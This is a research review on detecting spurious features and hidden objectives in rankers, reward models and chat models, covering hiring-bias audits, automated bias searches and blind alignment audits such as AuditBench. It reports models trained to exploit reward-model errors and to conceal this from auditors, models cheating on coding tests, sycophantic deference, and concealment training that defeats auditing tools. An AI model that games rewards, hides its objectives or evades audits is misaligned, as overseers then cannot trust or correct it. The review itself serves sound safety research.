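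They then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture. The gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 points to 11. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models had to reason in writing before deciding, but a gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences reached 12 points overall and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description had little effect.

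Reading the models' reasoning wouldn't have exposed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the model's reasoning never mentioned either.

Gao and colleagues later found racial gaps in the same direction as Karvonen and Marks, but the largest was only 3.0 points. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later that they tested, nine significantly favoured Black-named applicants and none favoured white-named ones. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The prompts named the employer, job and location but did not describe the company's culture or include a top-10% rule, which may explain some of the difference.

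*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés. Applicants with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Instructing the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, while removing the name eliminated nearly all of the effect. This supports Karvonen and Marks's finding that instructions are an unreliable fix. But neither of the later studies compared simple prompts with realistic ones, so they don't test whether realistic context brings out the bias.

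A simple test can also exaggerate a bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a study of six small models, warns that its short candidate profiles and explicit demographic fields probably produced larger effects than full résumés would. Because a simple test can err in either direction, a developer needs to test with the prompt and type of document that the real system will use.

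### Edits that change more than one thing

A counterfactual pair is informative only if the edit changes nothing relevant except the attribute being tested. To signal race without a name, Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to each résumé. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, but the colleges may also differ in prestige and academic focus. Karvonen and Marks also used a separate dataset to find the directions in the models' internal representations that correspond to race. Neutralising those directions shrank the gap, which is the best evidence that race played a part.

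In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) measured how much such entanglement can matter. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five language models to estimate a salary for each. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, as well as in name, title and pronouns.

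In a follow-up on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Attributing the whole gap to the applicant's name would therefore have overstated the name's effect. The gap also runs in the opposite direction to the one Karvonen and Marks found, perhaps partly because of the wording and partly because estimating a salary is a different task from offering an interview.

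### Rewriting twice

When a language model writes the edits, it also tends to tidy the text. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduces a correction for this in tests of reward models. The language model rewrites a response to change the property, then rewrites the result to change it back. The test compares only the two rewrites, so that both texts have been through the same tidying.

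They demonstrated the method on a property that shouldn't affect a film review's reward, namely whether it starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, corrected the typos without being asked:

| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

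Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points, which is really the cost of the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of 0. In general, if $R$ is the reward and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is response $y$ rewritten so that the property is present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$), the estimate for a response that has the property is

$$\delta = R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

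For a response without the property, the rewrites go in the opposite order. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it. A second test, on whether length affects a classifier of positive and negative reviews, also gave a result of about zero. Both tests show that rewriting twice can prevent a false alarm, but because the expected effect was about zero each time, they don't show that it measures a real effect accurately.

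The correction works if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on whether the property is present. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because the rewriter has to invent material to lengthen a response and cut material to shorten it.

For several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller when measured by rewriting responses twice than by simply comparing long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that the supposed preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of such simple comparisons. This can't fully explain the preference in every reward model, since Fein and colleagues found length effects by padding the same correct answers.

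Another safeguard is to edit in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a suspected behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses and removes it from the higher-scoring one. It counts the behaviour as confirmed only if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it. A rewriter that improves every response it edits would raise both scores and so fail the check. But a failed check is ambiguous, because the behaviour may not affect the score or the rewriter may have made the edit badly.

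### Unrealistic inputs and features that move together

Even a clean edit can produce an input that the ranker would never receive in practice, such as when "female" is changed to "male" on an application from a graduate of a women's college. The ranker learned nothing about such people in training, so its response may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants. In an extreme case, Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder, and GPT-4o's safety filter led to refusals 42% of the time.

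MacAvaney and colleagues acknowledged that altered documents may not resemble real ones, and offered two alternatives. Researchers can search a collection for pairs of real documents that differ in the property of interest but match on another, such as length. They can also reuse pairs that people wrote for a different purpose, such as sentences before and after a correction for fluency. Both methods give realistic text, but documents that match on one property may still differ in others that nobody measured.

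Counterfactual tests can also fail when features are correlated. If a database stores the university twice, editing only one copy produces a contradictory record, and the test can miss the penalty, as masking one copy did. Wu and Xiao avoided this by changing all the proxies at once. In one set of tests, an audit that left all the proxies out of the prompt missed the entire effect of about 14 points. An audit that included only one of two proxies underestimated the effect by about 5 points, though this difference was within the margin of error.

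When a test changes several features together, the result doesn't show which of them the ranker relies on. A developer can edit each feature alone, then the whole group, and compare the results. Deciding which other features should change along with an edited feature raises the same causal questions as counterfactual fairness.

Even a test that avoids all these problems covers only the features that someone has listed. A ranker with 30 input columns has 435 pairs of columns, plus larger combinations. A ranker that reads free text has no complete list of features, although a search program can propose edits that people might not think of.

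## Can automated search name proxies that nobody listed?

Researchers have recently begun using language models to list candidate proxies. The language model reads sample inputs with their scores and proposes features that might explain the scores. A program then tests each proposed feature with counterfactual edits, and in some versions the language model varies the best candidates for another round of tests. These searches have found proxies that few people would have thought to test, but nobody has measured well how many they miss.

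### The search loop

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, ran this kind of search on a leading reward model from the Skywork family. They first needed a definition of bias that a program could check. Let $y_1$ and $y_0$ be two versions of a response to prompt $x$, with and without some attribute $A$, and let $r$ be the reward. They measured

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big], \qquad J(A) = \Pr(\text{judge prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_0),$$

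where the judge is another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a tie counts as half. The attribute is a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that the reward model favours it and the judge does not. The second condition excludes attributes that make a response better.

They searched 20 topics separately, because a preference may exist only for some kinds of prompt. On a broad mix of prompts, for example, adding a list changed the reward by only 0.02 on average, but on requests for how-to guides it raised the reward by 2.30. For each topic, the search went as follows:

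1. Six open models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several answers to the same prompt and proposes attributes that the high-scoring ones tend to share. Its instructions don't mention reward-model bias, so that it won't simply recite the known ones.
3. GPT-5-mini edits responses to add each proposed attribute, changing as little else as possible, and the program estimates $R(A)$ and $J(A)$.
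4. The program keeps the candidates closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the program returns to step 3.

The search tests about 320 attributes per topic over five rounds. When Wang and colleagues held that number fixed, five rounds worked better than three, and three worked better than testing all the attributes at once. They ran each version only once, so this result is weak evidence that the evolutionary part of the design helps.

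### From candidates to findings

With several thousand candidates, some will look like biases by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retested the remaining candidates on held-out prompts with a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. They then removed duplicates by hand, along with attributes that people wouldn't find undesirable. This left 17 candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, and they tested these candidates once more on unseen prompts.

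For both tests they used three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast), because any one rewriter may change more than the attribute. In the final test they took the second-smallest of the three p-values, so an attribute needed support from at least two rewriters. They then doubled that p-value and multiplied it by 17. If the rewriters gave 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.4, the result would be 0.0002 × 2 × 17 = 0.0068, below their threshold of 0.01.

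Ten of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge. One was an unsourced quotation from a named official in answers about events that never happened. Another was a claim to learn continuously from conversations. Three of the seven failures, including ending with "Hope this helps!", raised the reward, but the judge showed no significant preference against them.

The other four had no reliable effect on the reward, though three of them had looked strong when GPT-5-mini made the edits. For example, long, multi-sentence bullet points in ideas for TikTok videos raised the reward by 6.37 with GPT-5-mini, but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two rewriters. Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini during the search to save money, so the search probably selected for that model's editing habits as well as for real biases. A developer with only one rewriter could easily have reported all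 three as findings.

### Triple spaces

The strangest confirmed bias was a preference for triple spaces between words, in answers to questions about politics. The search reached it in four steps:

| Step | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
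| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search that led to the triple-space bias began with a typo in one sampled response. The first two attributes lowered the reward and were probably kept only because the judge disliked them so much. Checks found no triple spaces in any of the sampled responses, so the language model could not have found this bias by reading the samples. In the final test, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3, depending on the rewriter, while the judge preferred the version with them about 2% of the time.

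The effect varied widely across the other topics. Triple spaces raised the reward by 2.37 when users wanted someone to affirm a conspiracy theory and lowered it by 3.68 when they wanted a workplace email. The average over all 20 topics is only 0.07, so a test that pooled them would probably have missed the bias.

### What the search could have missed

To estimate how often the search catches a bias, Wang and colleagues injected their own biases. They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They added a bonus to the reward of every response with the attribute, subtracted the same amount in the copy of the reward model used as the judge, and added random noise to both scores. Then they checked whether the language model proposed the right attribute.

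The language model often proposed the "Sure" opening even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. Wang and colleagues note that this suggests it also proposes attributes that don't separate high scores from low ones. A conspicuous attribute may therefore be listed whether or not it affects the reward model's scores.

The language model did much better when a substantial share of the sampled responses had the attribute and a substantial share lacked it. If nearly every response contains a list, or almost none does, the scores provide little evidence about lists. Varying the candidates can overcome this, as it did with triple spaces, but that variation came from a chance typo.

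Each condition had only ten runs, so five successes would be compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 24% to 76%. The test also covered only the proposal step and three easily visible attributes, so it didn't measure the catch rate of the whole search. Wang and colleagues think they probably haven't missed any obvious and pervasive biases, but they take the 13 topics without a finding as a sign that other biases remain.

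### Candidate proxies as executable rules

People can disagree about which texts a description such as "overly formal" covers. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) avoided this in *UNMASK* by having a language model write each candidate as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They tested the method on text classifiers, mainly ones trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

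GPT-4o read 5,000 of these pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposed 625 surface patterns. Repairing faulty code and merging duplicates left 172. A program checked all 5,000 pairs for each pattern, then used 70% of the pairs to test whether the pattern was associated with a label, correcting for the number of tests. The ten best patterns that showed the association again in the remaining 30% went on to the next stage.

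The odds ratio measures the strength of an association. One rule matched sentence pairs in which the first sentence contained "always", "all" or "every" and the second contained "never", "none" or "no". About 83% of the matching pairs were contradictions, odds of nearly 5 to 1. A third of all pairs were contradictions, odds of 1 to 2, so the odds ratio is about 10.

An association between a rule and a label in the data does not show that a classifier relies on the rule. To test for reliance, the study used GPT-4o to rewrite pairs so that the rule became false but the correct label stayed the same. Running the rule's code confirmed that the rule was false, and a second language model checked the label without being told the expected one. A human reviewer later looked at 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label. A rule passed if the edits significantly lowered the classifier's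 probability for the associated label, by more than 3 percentage points on average.

Nine of the ten rules passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pretraining. They included word overlap between the two sentences and negation in the second, two shortcuts researchers already knew in this dataset. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of "follows" by 11 to 15 points.

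### Correlation in the data and use by the model

The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is the best evidence that a correlation in the data is not enough to show that a model relies on it. One rule, which looked for a word such as "there" or "is" in the first sentence and "no" or "none" in the second, had an odds ratio of 5.4. Both classifiers had learned from the same data, but on the same 78 edited pairs, the test statistic was −3.13 for BERT and −0.11 for RoBERTa.

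Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the rule with an odds ratio of 10, which failed for both classifiers. That example is weaker because the test had only 27 pairs, and the average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the rules that passed for BERT. A larger test might well have confirmed the rule.

On film reviews, the method found ten rules in each of two datasets, mostly lists of words such as "excellent" or "terrible", with odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen had enough examples for the causal test, and none passed. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct because such words are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion, but the test doesn't measure legitimacy. Each edited review had to express the same opinion as before, so the classifier could still predict the opinion from the rest of the text.

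In a third task, detecting toxic comments, all ten rules passed when the edits removed several patterns at once. The largest effect, about 67 points for BERT, came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are good evidence that a comment is toxic, so the method had confirmed that the classifier relied on a feature most people would want it to use.

Other rules for this task were more useful. The search recovered six of the eight identity groups that the dataset's creators had annotated, including Muslim, Black and LGBTQ people, without using any demographic labels. It missed men and women. The ten single words with the strongest statistical link to toxicity were all insults and recovered none of the groups.

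Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the data screen on human preferences between chatbot responses, without testing any reward model. In one subset, people were more likely to prefer responses that named a Harry Potter house. This pattern replicated on held-out data but probably reflects the topics of a few questions. A developer who used only the screen would have had to investigate the pattern.

### Who decides what counts as an error?

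Wang and colleagues' definition misses any preference that the judge shares. If the reward model and the judge both favor confident answers, $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the search discards confidence as a candidate. In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) searched for biases in judge models themselves.

The search began with seven known biases. A larger "teacher" model took many pairs of answers and rewrote the worse answer in each pair to display one of these biases. The judge then chose between the two answers and explained its choice. The teacher read the explanations for the wrong choices and named new biases that might account for those errors. To check a new bias, the teacher rewrote the wrong answers in a separate test set to display it. If the judge's error rate rose at all, the bias was added to the list for the next round.

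This produced between 14 and 48 validated biases, with names such as "novelty bias", for each of seven small judges. The standard for validation is much lower than Wang and colleagues' standard. If a judge guessed at random, about half the worthless candidate biases would pass. The judge with the most validated biases, 48, already had an error rate of 48.6% before rewriting, so it was close to guessing.

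Length is another problem. When Lai and colleagues checked two of the judges, the rewritten answers raised the error rate by about 21 percentage points on average, but by only about 2 points after they were cut back to their original length. Cutting may also have removed the text that displayed the bias, so length may not explain the whole difference. Still, the check gives little support to the claim that there are dozens of separate biases.

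He and colleagues used recorded human preferences instead of a judge. They trained small language models to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, using the results of their two-way edits as feedback. After training, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed in both directions, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o. If each edit moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter would pass.

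To look for biases, the researchers took 50 pairs of responses and kept an explanation only if the reward model disagreed with the human preference and both edits worked. Another language model merged these explanations into six suspected shortcuts, including padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. The researchers then retrained the reward model on examples in which the worse response displayed one of the six. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data. On a second benchmark, the targeted data raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5, and the ordinary data raised it to 70.1. Targeting the shortcuts therefore helped repair the reward model, but these results don't confirm each shortcut separately.

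Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, did not use a list of candidate proxies. Their method uses the reward model's own scores to steer a text generator towards responses that the reward model gets wrong, then retrains the reward model on those failures. They report that this improved robustness by an average of 35% to 45%.

| Study | Where the search looks | Result | Validation |
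|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Sampled responses and their rewards | 10 confirmed biases | Three rewriters, a judge model and unseen prompts |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Training texts | 9 of 10 rules for BERT, 6 for RoBERTa | Replication, then edits with a significance test |
| Lai and colleagues | Judges' explanations of wrong choices | 14 to 48 biases per judge | Any rise in the error rate |
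| He and colleagues | Pairs on which the reward model and people disagree | 6 suspected shortcuts | Edits in both directions, then retraining |
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Generated responses that the reward model gets wrong | Failures, without named features | Robustness after retraining |

A developer who only wants a more robust reward model may not need to name the proxies. But to find out whether a ranker uses a forbidden proxy, someone would have to work out what the failures have in common.

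### Names that fit only part of the cause

A confirmed description can still be too narrow. After the search found the preference for unsourced quotations, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader attribute by hand, which covered specific but invented details about the fictitious event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52, while the judge preferred the result only 16% of the time. The quotations are probably one case of a wider preference for invented detail, so a developer who penalised only quotations would leave most of the problem in place.

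The feature that a search names may also not be the one that raises the reward model's score. One of the ten confirmed biases is toward suggesting that users distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional. In some of the published examples, the original response was a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", and the rewriter only added the suggestion. The reward model may be giving higher scores to replies that are slightly longer or less curt. A developer could check this by adding a neutral sentence of the same length instead. Whether the suggestion is a fault is also debatable, although the judge rated it unfavorably.

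These follow-up checks take staff time, which may cost more than the search. A full run of UNMASK on the sentence pairs cost about $9.54 in language model fees. Most of that went to writing the edits, which were used for both classifiers. The judge was the main expense for Wang and colleagues, so they limited their experiments to one family of reward models.

### Thousands of numeric columns

All five groups tested their methods on text. Parts of the search would be easier in a recommender with thousands of numeric features, because a program can change a number directly, without a rewriter that introduces its own patterns. A program can also run a rule such as "price below $20 and last visit within three days" as written, so the screening and replication steps from UNMASK would need few changes.

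Proposing candidates would be harder. A language model can't infer much from a column called "emb_117", so the developer would have to supply documentation or choose candidates statistically. In the Walmart study, Cao and colleagues attempted part of this step by asking language models to pick a grocery recommender's most important features. The models' choices were unreliable, and the researchers didn't use the results to propose and test further candidates.

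Testing every pair of columns instead would take a great deal of computing. With 5,000 columns there are about 12.5 million pairs, so trying each pair on just 200 lists would mean reranking 2.5 billion lists. A Bonferroni correction for that many tests would also raise the threshold for the test statistic from 1.96 to about 5.9. Detecting an effect of a given size would then need roughly nine times as much data, which a large company could get from its logs.

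The edits would also have to keep the columns consistent with each other. A user can't have made more purchases in the past week than in the past month, so it would be safer to edit the user's history and recompute every column that depends on it. The triple-space result is a reason to run the search separately for different groups of users and products, because opposite effects can cancel out.

The judge is the hardest part to replace. A language model can recognize that triple spaces make an answer worse, but nobody can tell from two rows of numbers which product a customer would be happier with. The developer would need an independent measure of value, such as ratings from a panel of users, or purchases and returns from a small share of traffic that sees products in random order. The developer could then search for rules that move products up the list without a matching rise in that measure.

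## How often do blind red teams succeed, and which tools help them?

In red teaming, people or AI agents search freely for a defect that nobody has described to them. They can notice an odd output, guess at the cause, and design the next test around that guess, whereas a fixed list of tests can only find faults its author thought of. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public exercises, in which ordinary people try a system in ways experts might not anticipate, and automated exercises, in which software generates the test cases.

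The best evidence on how often red teams succeed comes from blind audits of models with a planted defect, because a team's success can only be scored if someone knows the right answer. The well-documented audits tested chat models rather than rankers, although the defect in the best-known one came from a ranker's errors.

### A chatbot trained on a faulty scorer

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate or penalising advice to see a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that presented these errors as the findings of an Oxford study. They then used a simulated reward model with 47 of the errors to reward Claude for exploiting them, and trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

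The model also began to exploit the other five errors that the researchers had held out of this second stage. When a news article in the prompt described a new reward-model error, the model sometimes exploited it. So the model had learned a general tendency to produce whatever reward models overrate, as well as 47 separate habits.

This makes the case relevant to rankers, because a chatbot can pick up the features that its reward model wrongly rewards. A company might first notice its reward model's errors in the chatbot's responses, such as chocolate in recipes. The auditors in this study could examine only the chatbot, but a developer who has the reward model can edit responses and see directly how the scores change, as the automated searches did.

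### What the four teams did

Four teams audited the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Some of them used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into components that each tend to respond to one concept. Researchers label a component by reading the texts that activate it most. Some teams also used prefilling, where they wrote the first words of the model's answer and let the model continue.

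| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Found a component for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Same as Team 1 | Catalogued odd behaviour, used prefilling, then found the same kind of component | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Got keywords from prefilled answers and searched the data for them | 10 |
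| 4 | Conversation through an API only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

The first three teams succeeded by finding the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the pretraining data they received. They could then get the full list of errors from the documents or by asking the model. A correct report had to trace the model's odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself to reward-model errors, and list more than 90% of the 52 errors. Team 4 identified less than 15%, or at most seven. This is the closest figure to a catch rate for spurious features, though it comes from a single team.

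Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the training data. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the data, because Team 4 consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic. The task was possible without the data, because some of Team 3's prefilled answers mentioned the Oxford study, and the model would describe the study when asked about it. But Marks and colleagues think Team 4 had too many possible explanations to consider. It couldn't rule out, for instance, that someone had trained each odd behavior separately.

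The count of three successes out of four overstates how well the teams did. The organisers had planned only one team with sparse autoencoders, but one member found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake. The organisers then split the team in two so that the rest could continue. Under the original plan, the result would have been two successes out of three.

The audit also gives no false alarm rate, because no team received a model without a planted defect. The teams did follow some false leads. Two spent time on the model's answer that the year was 2025, and some looked for coded messages in the atomic numbers and population figures it kept adding to answers.

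The biggest difference from a ranker is that the training data here contained a written explanation of the fault. A search engine's click log wouldn't include a description of, for example, the ranker's bias towards long pages. An auditor could still use the log to check which features go with clicks, but that probably wouldn't lead to an answer in 90 minutes.

### Did the sparse autoencoders help?

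Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the components this sentence activated. The team went through nearly 200 of them before finding one that responded to text about reward-model errors.

Marks and colleagues later tried a much simpler method, a semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning. When they used the same sentence as the query, one of the synthetic documents came up 20th. The search didn't use the audited model, so Team 1's success is weak evidence that looking inside the model was necessary.

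Sparse autoencoders had an advantage when the auditor started from an example of the odd behaviour. Semantic search, given a recipe with chocolate in it, finds other recipes. But when the model answered a question about wedding rings and added gold's atomic number, the autoencoder component for reward-model errors was the 18th most active out of a million. The researchers already knew the answer before this test, and a blind auditor might not have recognised that the component was important.

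Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same defect in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They tried two ways of getting the model to reveal its secret without examining its internals. The first has the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the second has it continue a third-person text about "the assistant". In the original study, the first method revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after concealment training. The original model may have been easier to expose because technical problems had cut that training short.

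The replication also used an existing sparse autoencoder that had never been trained on the synthetic documents. One of its components activated when the model showed any of three planted habits, which were adding population figures, recommending films and encouraging people to vote. In the original Llama model, the same component responded mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry terms, so an auditor who looked up its usual meaning could easily have dismissed it. No blind teams took part, so we don't know whether the autoencoder would have helped them.

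### AI agents as auditors

AI agents can repeat an audit many times, which human teams can't do once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an Anthropic agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. The agent found seven of ten behaviours implanted in test models. If those ten were a random sample, its true success rate could be from about 35% to 93%.

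In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tested a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, by having agents audit the chatbot from the four-team study. The tool consists of two language models. The first describes the audited model's internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

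Agents with natural language autoencoders but no access to the training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Agents that had neither succeeded in less than 3% of runs, even with other internal tools. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, with or without the training data. They had components for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them.

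The new tool is less useful for finding proxies. It helped agents connect the odd habits to a common cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. Someone repairing a reward model needs a list of the wrongly rewarded features more than an explanation of why the chatbot has these habits. The tool's descriptions can also be false, so every lead needs checking.

Agents did worse when they received data from later training stages as well as the pretraining data, because they assumed the fault came from the later stages and mostly searched there. Agents that received only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

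### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest head-to-head comparison of auditing tools. The researchers implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour into some models with example conversations and into others with documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four versions of each behaviour and 56 models.

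The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the model in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess matched the implanted behaviour. The study ran 16 audits for each combination of model and configuration, for a total of 11,648.

The tools that worked best used a second language model to generate many varied prompts. The table gives the average success rate over all 56 models.

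| Tool added to conversation | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent talks to the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | The model continues many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | The model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | The model continues many answers that someone else began | 51.6% |
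| The same three, without generated prompts | The agent has to think of its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | The agent reads about conversations that grew out of 106 standard instructions | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The software shifts the model's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

A summary that Sheshadri and colleagues published in March 2026 gives the first figure as about 37%.

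The test is generous because it allows ten guesses. Even a successful run may include nine that don't match the planted behaviour, and a developer would have to investigate them all. Those nine aren't necessarily false alarms, since some could describe real faults that Llama already had.

Success rates also varied widely between behaviours. With conversation alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. If every run independently had the average 35.5% chance of success, four runs would find 83% of behaviours. But because some behaviours are much easier to find than others, repeating the same audit will mostly find the easy ones again. Changing the tool may help more. With Petri's summaries, the agent found deference in 41 of 64 runs, though it found the concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

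### Tools that look inside the model

AuditBench also tested four kinds of internal tool. Besides sparse autoencoders, these were:

- **The logit lens**, which shows what words the model would produce if its calculation stopped partway through.
- **Activation oracles**, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
- **Steering vectors**, which add a fixed pattern to the internal activity to change how the model responds. The researchers tried one for honesty and one derived from prefilled confessions.

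On the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by about 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

Sparse autoencoders did help in individual cases. One group of models argued against AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. For the easiest version, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs using conversation alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed components related to AI governance and so led the agent to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompt-generating tools.

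Success depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the behaviour. Text completion with generated prompts found it in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. But on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and received the stronger concealment training, no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 points. The 58% average therefore depends partly on the mix of models in the benchmark.

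### When the evidence is there but the investigator misses it

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output was enough to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The test is easier than an audit because the language model is given the answer and only has to recognise it in the output.

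One reason was that agents didn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents tried prefilling, they often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. Generating the prompts automatically solved much of this problem.

Tools could also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have.

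In other cases the agent saw the right evidence but didn't understand it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed components for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. People can have the same difficulty. In the 200-person study of explanations, most explanations didn't lead people to reject a faulty image classifier.

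Haiku 4.5 is a small model that newer ones have surpassed, and a stronger investigator would probably use the same tools better. Still, anyone choosing a tool for an audit should test it with the investigators who will use it.

### Implanted faults and natural ones

An audit can miss a behaviour because the model barely shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their stated behaviour in more than half of the responses to relevant prompts and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama versions, which may do better on this check, but it would be worth running before counting a failed audit as a miss.

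Even when implanted behaviours are equally strong, some are much easier to find than others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to implant harmless quirks in small language models, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of tools that examine the models' internals still varied widely. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's ordinary training data, which is closer to how a real ranker picks up a proxy. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that how well auditing tools perform correlates with measures of how realistic the implanted behaviour is.

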